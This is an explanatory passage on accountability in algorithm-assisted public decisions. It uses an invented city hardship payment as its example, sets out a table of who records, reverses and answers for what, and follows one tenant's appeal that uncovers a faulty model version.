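In the invented example of the city's hardship payment, tenants must have unaffordable rent and no cheaper home nearby. A company's model estimates each tenant's chance of finding a cheaper home. A caseworker then makes a recommendation, and a committee of three officials decides.

| Who | Must record | Can reverse | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supplier | Each version, its test results and the data behind it | Its own changes to the model | Whether the model performs as promised |
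| Head of housing | Why the city uses the model, and what error rate it accepts | Use of the model, and any group of decisions it affected | The choice to use the model, and its overall record |
| Caseworker | The facts, the model's estimate, and her own view from before she saw it | Wrong facts, and her reliance on the estimate | The accuracy of the file and her recommendation |
| Committee | Each member's view on both conditions | The caseworker's recommendation | The decision and the reasons in the letter |
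| Appeal officer | New findings on the facts, and the cause of any error | The committee's decision | A fair and prompt appeal |
| Independent auditor | Results of random checks and test cases | Nothing, but can require a public reply | The quality of the tests |

Amina applies for the payment, and the caseworker notes that Amina has contacted twelve landlords without success. The caseworker opens the model's estimate only after recording this. The estimate gives Amina an 80% chance of finding a cheaper home, but the caseworker still recommends the payment and writes down why. The committee agrees that Amina can't afford her rent, but refuses the payment because two of its three members trust the estimate.

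The city decided in advance that the votes on the two conditions would settle each claim. This avoids the discursive dilemma, so the city can truthfully tell her in the letter that most of the committee thought she could find a cheaper home nearby. The letter also mentions the estimate and explains how to appeal.

Amina sends the appeal officer the landlords' replies. He finds that the model counted homes that were no longer available, and he overturns the refusal. He reports the fault to the head of housing, who suspends that version of the model and reopens every refusal that relied on it, including those of tenants who never appealed. Elected councillors can ask her why the city hadn't found the fault earlier, and she can ask the supplier, whose contract requires it to answer. The two committee members must explain why they preferred the estimate to the caseworker's evidence.

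This would be too much work for a parking permit, but it is easier to justify for a payment that decides whether someone keeps her home. It could also become a formality, for example if busy caseworkers looked at the estimate first and then recorded the same view as their own. The auditor could detect this by adding test cases with deliberately wrong estimates and counting how many caseworkers agreed with them.
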